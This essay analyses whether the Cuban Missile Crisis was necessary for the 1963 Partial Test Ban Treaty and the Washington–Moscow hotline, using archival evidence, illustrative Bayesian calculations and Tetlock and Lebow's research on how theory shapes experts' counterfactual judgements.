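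Kennedy announced in the speech that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*, Khrushchev later called it the greatest speech by any American president since Roosevelt. He said this to Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator in Moscow, so some of the praise may have been politeness. That doubt applies less to a CIA report written the day after the speech, which said that a Soviet official at an international organisation had told the agency's source that the prospects for a test ban were now better. However, the three leaders had already agreed by letter to hold high-level talks, so the speech improved the mood of the Moscow meeting but did not bring it about.

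The links between all this and the missile crisis are weaker. The private correspondence predated the crisis, since Kennedy had already written that he was glad they could "continue to use this channel". In April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, reminded Khrushchev of their common interest in a test ban, citing the letters of February and March 1962 before those of October. After the crisis, trust rose in December, then collapsed over the number of inspections and was still low when Cousins arrived in April.

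The slow version best explains Kennedy's persistence. After the January talks failed, he could have given up on Khrushchev, as he nearly had in August 1961, but he sent an emissary instead. The memory of the missile crisis is a believable reason, and so is his fear of a world with twenty nuclear powers, which he described publicly in March 1963.

### The Moscow talks and the quarrel with China

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the three environments, coupled with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. As late as 9 July, Kennedy's advisers were unsure whether Khrushchev would agree to a partial ban without the pact.

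Some Western officials had expected Soviet relations with China to decide whether there would be a test ban. On 14 June Rusk told his colleagues Soviet worries about "bloc problems", which included the quarrel with China, might make Moscow more flexible. Six days later the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, said a test ban depended on the outcome of the coming talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties. These remarks deserve more weight than later explanations because both men made them before Khrushchev moved.

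The order of events does not quite match Ormsby-Gore's forecast. The Chinese delegation, led by Deng Xiaoping, began its talks in Moscow on 5 July, three days after Khrushchev's speech in East Berlin, so the failure of the talks cannot have caused his concession. He may well have expected them to fail, since the Chinese party had sent him a long open attack on Soviet policy in mid-June. It is also possible that he decided on a test ban first and that the ban then helped to wreck the talks, because the Chinese leaders regarded it as aimed at them.

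Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July. They raised a comprehensive ban to show that they preferred it, and he withdrew all his earlier offers on inspections. He compared Western promises to prevent spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. He would accept only the partial ban, which he thought would satisfy world opinion. The final communiqué only mentioned the proposed non-aggression pact between the alliances.

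Evidence from those ten days suggests that the Soviet motive involved China. Harriman came to believe that Khrushchev wanted to show up China as the only country refusing to cooperate on a highly emotional subject. At a reception on 24 July, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when it tested its first bomb. Her remark is the most interesting evidence because she was close to the Soviet decision and spoke without being asked. But she was speaking three weeks after the concession, to an American who would enjoy hearing it, and Moscow may have noticed this advantage only after it had acted.

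Other evidence from the talks, however, suggests that any Soviet wish to isolate China had limits. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb. Gromyko refused to let the withdrawal clause mention nuclear explosions, possibly because it would have looked as if Washington was pressing Moscow to deal with China.

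On 30 July, the CIA told the Joint Chiefs that the Soviet Union was interested in the treaty because it wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, was quarrelling with China, and hoped to relax tension in Europe so that it could cut military spending. Burr and Montford's summary of the briefing does not list fear after the missile crisis among these reasons. A defender of the claim could say that the wish to relax tension came from that fear, and the CIA was guessing at Soviet motives from outside.

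Nobody seems to have produced a Soviet document from the spring of 1963 in which Khrushchev explains to his colleagues why he was dropping the moratorium. If such a document cited Cuba, it would be a smoking gun for the popular argument. Its absence counts for little. Under Mahoney's rule, failing a smoking-gun test matters only when such evidence would normally be easy to find, and Soviet leaders often decided things in conversation, while their successors opened the archives only in part.

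### What historians of the treaty conclude

Burr and Montford, who edited the American documents, think the crisis played a real but limited part. They credit the private messages and Kennedy's speech with getting the talks moving. They do not say whether there would have been a treaty without the crisis.

Wittner also writes that the crisis gave the effort new impetus, but he emphasizes the movement against testing and Cousins as its representative. He credits the movement with the 1958 moratorium and much of the Senate's support for the treaty. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, reaches a similar view of Cousins from new documents and secret White House recordings. Track II diplomacy means efforts by private citizens to influence relations between states. Pietrobon considers Cousins's role important and overlooked, but grants that it was small.

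If these two historians are right about Cousins, the treaty was still in doubt six months after the crisis and might have failed if his conversation in April had gone differently. In that case, the fear caused by the crisis was not enough to produce the treaty. It could still have been necessary, but their research was not designed to test that.

Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, examines the Soviet side and asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a general easing of the Cold War. According to a student summary, *An Abstract of Vojtech Masny's “The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty”*, his answer is yes, because the United States did not press Khrushchev to go further. That judgement is more about what the treaty led to than what caused it. But it is consistent with Khrushchev wanting a broad settlement with the West, as is the pact he proposed on 2 July.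 He had been seeking a settlement over Germany since 1958, so the missile crisis would not be needed to explain such a motive.

### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule can show how these pieces of evidence combine, though the figures are not measurements. Suppose a reader knows only the record up to 28 October 1962 and gives even odds to the claim that, without the crisis, there would have been no atmospheric ban by October 1964.

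Suppose she thinks the offer of 19 December was three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds on the claim rise from even to 3 to 1. She then considers Khrushchev's eight-month refusal of a partial ban. She gives such a long refusal a probability of 0.3 if the crisis was what he needed, because she would have expected him to accept sooner, and 0.6 if he was going to accept anyway for reasons that developed in 1963. This halves the odds to 1.5 to 1. Finally, she judges the leaders' references to the danger of October, taken together, to be twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

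1 × 3 × 1/2 × 2 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75. The order in which she takes the evidence makes no difference.

Someone who believes that Khrushchev made the December offer mainly because he misunderstood Dean might replace the 3 with 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.6. The calculation also leaves out China. If the evidence for a Chinese motive is half as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the original odds of 3 to 1 fall to 1.5 to 1, again 0.6. With both changes, the odds are 0.75 to 1, or 0.43. All of these ratios are defensible, so a careful reader of the record of these months would stay fairly close to even odds.

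Multiplying ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. The leaders' references to the danger include Kennedy's letters of 28 October and 28 December and the New Year message from Moscow. A reader who counts these three separately and gives each a ratio of 2 multiplies the odds by 8 instead of 2, which brings them to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. But once Kennedy had written about the danger in October, he was likely to do so again in December, and Moscow was likely to answer in the same tone, whether or not the treaty depended on the crisis.

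The likelihood ratio for a later statement should be calculated with the earlier statements taken as given. If each later statement then has a probability of 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.85 when it is false, its likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Two such statements raise the odds that the claim is true from 3:1 to about 3.4:1, and the probability from 0.75 to 0.77.

The same mistake can also make the crisis look less important. Harriman's opinion about China, Mrs Gromyko's remark and the CIA's briefing all suggest a Chinese motive, but they are not all independent. The CIA was sending daily reports on the Sino-Soviet quarrel to Harriman and Kohler while they were in Moscow, so Harriman's opinion and the agency's rested partly on the same information. If the reader gives each of the three a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and treats them as independent, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.27. It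 falls only to 0.6 if she counts them as one piece of evidence with that ratio.

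## Why the hotline and the treaty call for different verdicts

The hotline memorandum of 20 June 1963 preceded the treaty by less than seven weeks, and the same two leaders approved both after the fright of the missile crisis. If the crisis explains one agreement much better than the other, timing alone can't account for the difference.

### A direct line before October 1962

The hotline idea grew out of a worry that nuclear war might start by mistake. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, dates the first unsuccessful proposal to 1958 or earlier. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in 1957 that enemies should keep channels open even during a war, so they could agree to limit it. Gerard Smith, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, proposed a link between Washington and Moscow, but other officials, the American military and the Kremlin objected.

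Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, campaigned publicly for the idea. In an open letter of 20 March 1960, part of which appears on the website This Day in Quotes, he urged Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a direct telephone line "to prevent the possibility of an accidental war". He also pressed the idea on Kennedy and Nixon when they ran for president that year, and on Khrushchev in person.

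*Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how both governments had put better communications into their disarmament plans by the summer of 1962. The American treaty outline of 18 April proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of March contained nothing similar, but on 16 July the Soviet Union added improved communications, exchanges of military missions and advance notice of large military movements. However, both plans called for general and complete disarmament, which had little prospect of adoption, and the Soviet government would not separate these measures from the rest of its plan.

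A week after the Soviet amendments, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy said he did not, adding, "I think the problem is not, at the present time, communications," according to *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, a history website's account of the news conference. He said the real problem was a difference of viewpoint. His delegation had proposed better communications in April, so this offhand answer may understate his government's interest. But three months before the crisis, the president evidently did not think slow messages needed his attention.

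### How slow were the messages?

The usual example of the problem is Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, in which he suggested that he could withdraw his forces if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. According to *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50* (2013), an article on the History channel's website, the Americans took more than twelve hours to process the letter, and by then a second message had arrived.

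The times on the telegrams can be used to check how long Khrushchev's letter took to get through. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington if clocks there were seven hours behind. The embassy translated it and dated its telegram 7 p.m., or noon in Washington. The first section of the telegram reached the State Department at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. According to a note on one copy of the letter, it went on to the White House at 9:15 p.m.

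The first letter therefore took about eleven and a half hours to arrive, so "nearly twelve" is right and "more than twelve" is slightly too long. Calling all of this time "decoding" is misleading, because the embassy spent more than two hours translating and preparing the text before sending it. The second message, which demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey, came the next morning, after the first had reached the White House but before Kennedy had answered it. Time wrote in April 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, which is too low for this letter, perhaps because the details were still secret.

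Both sides improvised faster ways to send messages. On 26 October Alexander Fomin, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy, took a possible settlement to the American television reporter John Scali over lunch. Two days later Khrushchev broadcast his agreement to remove the missiles. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me". The White House gave his answer to the press at 4:35 p.m., and the telegram carrying it to Moscow is timed at 5:03 p.m.

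It is less clear that the delays made the crisis more dangerous. Miller points out that speed can do harm when haste is dangerous or when ambiguity would help one side back down. Khrushchev began his letter by doubting that more secret letters "at such a distance" would add much to what he and Kennedy had already told each other. Kennedy had told reporters something similar in July. But the crisis could lead to a hotline as long as both governments believed afterwards that the delays had been dangerous, even if they were wrong.

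### From working paper to memorandum

On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis, the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper proposed several measures, including an emergency communications link, and suggested that governments could adopt them together or separately, so the link no longer had to wait for general disarmament.

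The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Citing a memoir by Mason Willrich, who drafted the American negotiators' instructions, Miller writes that this surprised officials in Washington and that they attributed it to the missile crisis. Their explanation was a guess about Soviet motives, and Willrich published it more than forty years later. Their surprise is better evidence, because it suggests that officials who followed Soviet policy closely had seen no sign of it coming.

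The date of the acceptance is also hard to explain by a general improvement in relations. The Soviet delegation had ended the New York test ban talks on 31 January, according to the Office of the Historian, and Khrushchev was still angry about inspections in April. The Soviet government apparently wanted the hotline for its own sake. But nearly four months is a long time for a frightened government to consider a teletype link, even though the Geneva committee was in recess for part of it.

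After that, the work went quickly. The American delegate, Charles Stelle, and his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, were due to begin private talks on 9 April, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*. They signed the memorandum ten weeks later, choosing written messages over a telephone. Time reported that Kennedy thought a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. The link began operating on 30 August.

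Kennedy had dismissed the idea of a direct line eleven months before his speech at American University on 10 June 1963, in which he said he hoped one would prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis. He made no comparable reversal on the test ban, which he had supported since 1956.

### Five points of comparison

| | Hotline | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
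| Did the crisis expose the fault that the agreement repairs? | Yes, urgent messages took hours to arrive | No, the dangers of fallout were already well known |
| How long had governments negotiated? | About ten weeks, on an idea at least four years old | Nearly five years |
| Which other causes were at work? | Older fears of accidental war and a small public campaign | Fallout, protest, the spread of nuclear weapons, the Soviet quarrel with China and the deadlock over inspections |
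| What did each side give up? | Some money and equipment | Tests in three environments |
| Did it need ratification? | No | Yes, including the votes of two-thirds of the senators present |

The causal explanation for the hotline has few steps. Messages were slow, officials noticed, and they proposed a faster link. Any explanation of how the crisis led to the treaty has to rely on the leaders' fear, their trust in each other or Kennedy's position at home, and the evidence for each is disputed.

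The hotline also has fewer rival explanations than the treaty. Gorkin's campaign had been running for more than two years without success, and the fear of accidental war was older still. Neither seems to have grown much stronger that winter for reasons unrelated to Cuba, whereas the Soviet quarrel with China did.

Neither side gave up much for the hotline, while the treaty required much more of both. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for the link on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader, and an annex divided the costs. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*, the Americans sent four teletype machines to Moscow and received four East German ones. Both sides encrypted messages with single-use keys, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive codes.

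The hotline memorandum took effect as soon as the delegates signed it. During the Moscow talks, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that any test ban agreement would go to the Senate for its consent. A Senate vote on the hotline might not have been unanimous either, since the 1964 Republican platform attacked Kennedy for opening a line to an enemy before opening one to an ally.

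The hotline was cheap and needed no Senate vote, so a fairly weak cause was enough to produce an agreement. That makes it more likely that the two governments would eventually have set one up without the missile crisis, perhaps after some smaller scare. It doesn't explain why they agreed in 1963, because a hotline would have been just as cheap in 1961.

### The hotline was an old proposal too

The West drafted a partial test ban before October 1962, which is evidence that the treaty did not need the crisis. One might object that, by the same reasoning, earlier proposals for a direct link should count against the crisis as a cause of the hotline.

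The hotline proposals made before the crisis count for less because nobody in power was pushing for them. By September 1962 the two leaders were bargaining over the terms of a test ban, but the hotline was only a clause in two disarmament plans, and the president had publicly shown no interest in it. An agreement needs someone with authority to consider it urgent, and the evidence that anyone with authority saw the hotline that way begins after the crisis.

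This answer shows that a hotline in 1963 was unlikely without the crisis. It doesn't show that there would never have been one. Some illustrative figures make the difference clearer. Suppose, as in the earlier probability tree, that without the missile crisis there was a 0.4 chance of a serious Berlin crisis by October 1964. A Berlin crisis could have exposed the same slow communications, although the one in 1961 did not lead to a hotline. If the chance of a hotline by October 1964 was 0.3 with a Berlin crisis and 0.05 without one, the total chance was:

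0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15

If the missile crisis raised the chance of a hotline from 0.15 to 0.9, the probability that the crisis was necessary for the hotline is 1 − 0.15/0.9, or about 0.83, compared with 0.525 for an atmospheric ban. Both calculations assume that the crisis never prevented an agreement. That assumption is safer for the hotline, because a scare could hardly have made fast communications seem less useful.

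The contrast nearly disappears over a longer period. If the chance of a hotline by 1970 was 0.7 without the missile crisis and 0.95 with it, the probability of necessity is only 0.26, compared with 0.2 for an atmospheric ban by the same date. The crisis could therefore explain the hotline much better than it explains the treaty and still have mainly sped up both.

### Why the two agreements are not independent trials

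The same people negotiated the hotline and the treaty in the same months, and one success could have helped the other, so the two agreements are not independent tests of the crisis's effect. When the delegates signed the hotline memorandum, Kennedy (1963) hoped that agreement on "other more encompassing measures will follow". After the treaty was signed, Stelle told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the treaty had followed the hotline and called such measures "initial breakthroughs" (*ENDC/PV.152*).

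If the hotline made the governments more willing to try for a treaty, the crisis contributed to the treaty through the hotline. The contribution was probably small, because the three leaders had agreed to hold the Moscow talks before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum. But just twelve days after the signing, Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban, so some contribution can't be ruled out.

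The Soviet concessions were also similar, since both times the Soviet Union settled for part of what it had demanded as a whole. In April 1963 it accepted a communications link without the rest of its disarmament plan, and in July it accepted a ban on atmospheric tests without a halt to underground ones. A single change in Khrushchev's approach might explain both decisions. If the missile crisis caused that change, evidence about the hotline is also some evidence about the treaty. If the change came from his quarrel with China or from the cost of the arms race, the crisis contributed less to the hotline than it seems to have.

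Another limit is that both of these proposals succeeded. By July 1962 the two governments had also each proposed advance notice of military movements and exchanges of military missions, but neither measure became an agreement in 1963. This fits the idea that the crisis helped the hotline by exposing the fault it repaired. But the other two measures may have failed because they would have revealed more about each side's forces than a teletype link did.

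### Remedies that fit the fault

A shock most directly supports remedies for the failure it revealed. People who have just waited half a day for a letter can easily see the use of a faster link, and they can agree on one without settling older disputes. If a measure addresses some other problem, the shock can help only indirectly, for example by making leaders more anxious or more trusting, and this might lead them to a different measure or to none. By this reasoning, an AI incident in which two governments could not reach each other in time would be a much better argument for a hotline than for limits on AI systems.

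The principle is useful only if the fault is described narrowly. If the fault revealed in October 1962 was "the nuclear arms race", almost any arms control agreement fits it, including a test ban. A better rule is to count only faults that the participants complained about at the time. They complained about slow messages, and also that a superpower could secretly put nuclear missiles in a small country near its rival. A nuclear-free zone in Latin America fits the second fault. Brazil had already proposed one on 20 September 1962, and Kennedy's advisers discussed the idea on 26 October. But Latin American states did not sign a treaty to create the zone until 1967, and Cuba, where the problem arose, did not become a party until 2002.

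A remedy can also suit the problem well without restricting anyone. The hotline limits no weapons, and leaders can use it to make threats. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages over it. FAS credits the link with preventing a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. In Miller's less reassuring account, the Soviet premier, Kosygin, used it to warn of a "grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by ordering the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Schelling had hoped the hotline would be the first of many preparations for calming a crisis, but in 1984 he complained that few had followed.

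## How experts' theories shape their counterfactual judgements

Two historians who know the same letters and telegrams can still disagree about whether a test ban would have come without the missile crisis. The documents can't settle the question, so each historian must rely partly on a general view of how governments behave. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, measured how much such views affect experts' answers. A covering law is a general rule scholars use to explain particular events, such as the rule that nuclear weapons make rival states too cautious to fight.

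Their questions about the missile crisis covered how it ended, particularly how close it came to violence, but not whether it produced the test ban. Nobody seems to have run a similar study on the treaty, so we can only infer what their results mean for it.

### Three ways to reject a close call

A close-call counterfactual is a claim that a small change would have sent history down a very different path. An example is "If Vasili Arkhipov had agreed to launch the torpedo, there would have been a nuclear war." Such claims are unwelcome to anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace, because they imply that deterrence nearly failed in October 1962.

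In a correlational study of 87 specialists, Tetlock and Lebow looked at three defences against unwelcome close calls. The Arkhipov case can illustrate all three.

- Deny the antecedent: the officers were never likely to launch the torpedo.
- Deny the link: Kennedy would have treated one torpedo as an accident and held back.
- Say that history would have returned to its course: some shooting would have followed, but both leaders would have stopped it before it became a nuclear war. This is a second-order counterfactual.

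Specialists who believed more strongly that deterrence was robust were more resistant to claims of close calls. On average, resistance was 0.89 units higher for each one-unit increase in that belief (the regression coefficient). The relationship was stronger among those with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for definite answers. Lebow adds that the specialists most attached to theory were also the most likely to use the last of the three defences.

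This correlation doesn't show that the believers in deterrence were wrong. If deterrence is robust, an expert with good evidence for it should be sceptical of stories of near-disaster even before examining them, just as a chemist would be sceptical of a report that a glass of water nearly caught fire. Experts who doubted deterrence accepted close calls more readily, perhaps too readily.

Lebow himself takes a side in this dispute. In *Forbidden Fruit*, Lebow (2010) complains that supporters of deterrence never counted its failures against it and always blamed them on applying it too weakly. He also recommends using counterfactuals to show that important events such as the First World War were contingent, meaning they could easily have gone differently. His opinions may help explain why the study concentrates on experts who resist close calls, but they do not change its figures.

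Tetlock had already found the opposite habit in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998). Experts welcomed close calls that protected their beliefs, especially after a failed prediction. Someone who had expected the Communist Party to keep power in the Soviet Union, for example, could say that it almost did, because the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. The same person might dismiss an equally small accident that counted against their theory. This double standard is better evidence of bias than resistance to close calls alone, because someone with a consistent theory of how easily history changes course should treat both accidents alike.

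Fewer than 30 per cent of the experts Tetlock and Lebow approached took part. Those with strong views about historical method may have been more or less willing than others to answer a long questionnaire about it, so the size of the effect among experts in general is uncertain.

### Inevitability curves

Knowing how a crisis ended makes it hard to remember how uncertain the ending once seemed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975, and Lebow thinks it encourages scholars to treat surprising events as inevitable afterwards. Lebow and Tetlock ran an experiment with 76 experts to test whether the wording of a question could restore some of that uncertainty.

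They asked when some form of peaceful ending to the missile crisis became inevitable, and how probable such an ending was on the days before that. The answers form an inevitability curve, which rises to 1. They also asked when all the more violent endings became impossible, and how probable those endings were before then. These answers form an impossibility curve, which falls to 0. The crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, so the two probabilities should add to 1 on any day.

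When the same person answered both questions, the sum was 1.04, close to the correct value of 1. But when Tetlock and Lebow compared the groups by the question they answered first, the sum was 1.19. For example, if experts who start with peace give it a probability of 0.7 on some day, leaving 0.3 for violence, a sum of 1.19 means that experts who start with violence give violence 0.49. Experts who know the same history would then disagree about whether violence was fairly unlikely or about as likely as not.

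A question about peace probably leads people to think of reasons for restraint, such as Kennedy's private offer on the Turkish missiles. A question about violence is more likely to remind them of the submarine and the American pilot who was shot down. People who have already given one probability can work out the other by subtracting it from 1. Their two answers will then be consistent, but both will depend on which question came first, so a sum near 1 from one person is weak evidence that the wording had no influence.

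In 2000, Lebow wrote that the two wordings had produced systematically different answers even though they were almost side by side in the questionnaire. But the 2001 article reports only a small discrepancy when the same person answered both. The article is the better source because it gives the design and the numbers, whereas Lebow mentioned the result briefly in a review of other people's books.

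### Unpacking the violent endings

Another experiment, with 64 experts, tested what happens when people consider an outcome in detail. Tetlock and Lebow "unpacked" the violent endings by dividing them into six narrower possibilities and asking for the probability of each. These differed in whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, whether it killed more than a hundred people and, if it did, whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

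Dividing a set of outcomes should not change its total probability. The chance of rolling an even number on a fair die is a half, which equals the sum of the chances of rolling a two, a four and a six. But among experts with a low need for closure, the judged probabilities of peace and of the six violent subsets added up to 1.38 instead of 1.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained such results in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge how probable something is by how much support for it they can bring to mind, and that specific descriptions bring more to mind than a general one. Lebow cites a related 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues. Participants who read scenarios about what might happen to patients after therapy rated those events as more likely than other participants did, even after learning that the scenarios were hypothetical.

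Unpacking also weakened the influence of theory. The correlation between experts' theoretical beliefs and their judgements about the crisis was 0.61 without unpacking and 0.27 with it. The share of the variation in judgements associated with differences in belief (the square of the correlation) therefore fell from about 37 per cent to about 7 per cent. Experts who had to consider six specific ways the crisis could have turned violent could not rely as easily on a general opinion about deterrence.

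The sample was small for this kind of comparison. If half of the 64 experts judged the unpacked endings, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two correlations about one time in ten. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

Lebow's earlier account also differs from the published article here. He described three groups of experts. One received no prompts, the second saw three points where the crisis might have taken a different turn, and the third saw the same points with arguments that each turn was plausible. He wrote that experts saw more contingency in proportion to the prompting. The published article does not report that result, so it cannot show that each added detail has a predictable effect.

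Tetlock later reported a similar effect of unpacking in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), when experts judged whether the West had been bound to dominate the world. This extends the finding to a much longer period, but it comes from the same research programme. No independent team seems to have repeated the missile crisis experiments.

### Closed-minded coherence and open-minded incoherence

These results suggest a trade-off for anyone who consults experts. An expert with a strong theory and a high need for closure tends to give probabilities that fit together, partly because they all come from the same theory, so if the theory is wrong, the probabilities will all be wrong too. A more open-minded expert takes unfamiliar possibilities seriously, but may find so many of them believable that their probabilities add up to far more than 1, and anyone who bet at those odds would be certain to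 lose money.

Tetlock's research on forecasting gives some reason to prefer the open-minded expert. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock answer the economist John Cochrane's defence of hedgehogs, repeating that the hedgehog style was associated with the worst record in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

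However, forecasts can be scored once the events happen, so foxes eventually find out when they have forecast poorly. Nobody can score a judgement about 1963 without the missile crisis, and foxes can keep adding possibilities without being shown wrong. The advantage that open-minded experts have in forecasting may therefore be smaller when they judge counterfactuals.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, suggests expecting less of experts in general. He argues that experts have accumulated an unusual number of facts but have no reliable way to turn them into predictions. By this reasoning, a historian of the test ban deserves more trust about what Khrushchev wrote in September 1962 than about what he would have signed in 1964. This distinction is useful, but it goes too far if it means that the facts give a specialist no advantage. Someone who knows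 that the Western powers had already proposed a partial ban will make a better estimate than someone who doesn't.

The economist Bryan Caplan is more optimistic. In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, he accepts that Tetlock has found serious pitfalls but thinks counterfactuals covering only a decade or two can still be fairly clear. He argues that if Lenin had died early in 1917, his followers would not have overthrown the Kerensky government. Such coups are rare, and in decades of study Caplan has not come across another party that seriously considered one.

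The most useful version of the test ban question looks only two years ahead, well within Caplan's time limit. But his reasoning gives a less definite answer here than it does for Lenin. His method works best when an outcome was rare and nobody else was pursuing it. Arms control treaties between the superpowers were also rare in 1962, which favours the view that there would have been no ban without the crisis. The treaty doesn't meet the second condition, though, because three governments were seriously considering a ban before the crisis.

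### What each school would tend to say about the test ban

Tetlock and Lebow's results suggest that experts' opinions about the treaty will partly follow their theories, but a belief in deterrence could push them either way. Someone who thinks the crisis never came close to nuclear war might conclude that it mattered little and that a ban was coming anyway. But leaders can overestimate a danger, and a mistaken fear could still have led to a treaty. A deterrence theorist might also argue that Khrushchev became willing to settle only after Kennedy had forced him to retreat, in which case there would have been no ban without the crisis. An expert's view of how close the crisis came to war is therefore a poor guide to his view of the treaty.

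People who believe leaders learn from crises would tend to say there would have been no ban without the Cuban Missile Crisis. Khrushchev's eight months of refusal after the crisis are hard for this theory to explain, though its supporters can reply that learning takes time. They would probably agree that a scare over Berlin could have had the same effect as the one over Cuba.

A historian of protest would be more likely to expect a ban without the crisis, since continued atmospheric testing would have kept fallout in the news. This view also assumes that events would have led to the same outcome anyway. The historian would have to explain why public alarm would have persuaded Khrushchev to agree in 1963 or 1964 when it had not stopped him from exploding a 50-megaton bomb in 1961.

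Historians who regard Germany as the centre of the Cold War would probably argue that the treaty depended on Berlin and on Soviet fears of a West German bomb. If they think Khrushchev sent the missiles to gain leverage over Berlin, they would conclude that his failure in Cuba helped to end that dispute and that a ban would have come later without the crisis. If they think the fear of a West German bomb was reason enough to sign, they might expect a ban at about the same time. Neither version easily explains why Khrushchev accepted the treaty at the Moscow talks without the non-aggression pact he had proposed alongside it.

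A good test of these habits is to ask each expert whether the near-agreement of 1960 would have become a test ban if the Soviet Union had not shot down the U-2 that May. A historian of protest has a reason to say yes, because a ban in 1960 would show that a nuclear scare was unnecessary. Someone who believes that leaders learn from crises has a reason to say that the Paris summit would have failed anyway. If an expert treats accidents as decisive in 1960 and irrelevant in 1962, or the reverse, we should ask what evidence justifies the difference. Such evidence may exist, since the negotiators had agreed on much of a text by 1960.

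Computer simulation is another way to get definite predictions from a theory. Lebow describes Lars-Erik Cederman's work on the theory that states inevitably combine to balance against the strongest power. If that is true, global hegemons should rarely emerge, but they appeared regularly in Cederman's simulated worlds. A simulation of the test ban talks would need rules for how Khrushchev weighed China, Berlin and underground tests. Experts dispute those rules, so the simulation could show what each theory implies but not which theory is right.

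### Asking the question both ways

Tetlock and Lebow define good judgement as a balance between the intuitions that the two wordings bring out. For the treaty, the question is whether there would have been an atmospheric ban by October 1964 if Khrushchev had never decided to send the missiles. A reader can apply the definition by stating this question both ways, unpacking both answers equally and making the probabilities add up to 1.

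She should first ask how likely a test ban would have been without the crisis, and separately how likely no ban would have been. People who answer both questions together can subtract one answer from 100% to get the other, so it is better to put the questions to different people or ask them a few days apart.

Next, she lists several ways in which each outcome could have come about. For illustration, suppose she judges the routes to a ban as follows:

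- Khrushchev breaks with China and accepts the Western draft: 0.25
- the two sides compromise on a short moratorium underground: 0.15
- a scare over Berlin leads to a ban: 0.10
- some other route: 0.10

The routes to failure need the same treatment:

- the dispute over underground tests lasts until Khrushchev falls: 0.40
- a long quarrel over Berlin stops the talks: 0.30
- Kennedy or the Senate will not accept the terms: 0.15
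- some other route: 0.10

The bans add up to 0.60 and the failures to 0.95, for a total of 1.55. Dividing 0.60 by 1.55 gives a probability of 0.39 for a ban. The next table shows what she would have concluded if she had unpacked only one side or neither, assuming her undivided judgements were 0.35 for a ban and 0.75 for no ban.

| What she unpacks | A ban | No ban | Sum | Probability of a ban after dividing by the sum |
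|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Only the bans | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| Only the failures | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.27 |
| Both outcomes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.39 |

She can move her estimate by 17 percentage points without learning anything new about 1963, just by choosing which outcome to describe in detail. An advocate can shift an audience's estimate in the same way. A book that spends three chapters on how a treaty could have failed without the missile crisis will make the crisis look important, even if every chapter is accurate.

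Dividing by the sum is a crude correction because it assumes she has exaggerated every route in the same proportion. Before dividing, she should look for routes that overlap. For example, Khrushchev might have both broken with China and compromised on a moratorium, and she may have counted that case twice. She should also reconsider any route that seems likely mainly because it makes a vivid story, as a scare over Berlin does.

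Equal unpacking also depends partly on judgement. Listing four routes on each side is fair only if the routes are about equally broad, and there may have been more ways to fail than to succeed. The probability tree for a world without the crisis avoids sums above 1 because its branches divide a single total. Wording can still influence it, because its most important guess, the 0.5 chance of a ban without a Berlin crisis, comes from asking how likely success was. Anyone who uses the tree should also estimate the chance of failure on that branch directly.

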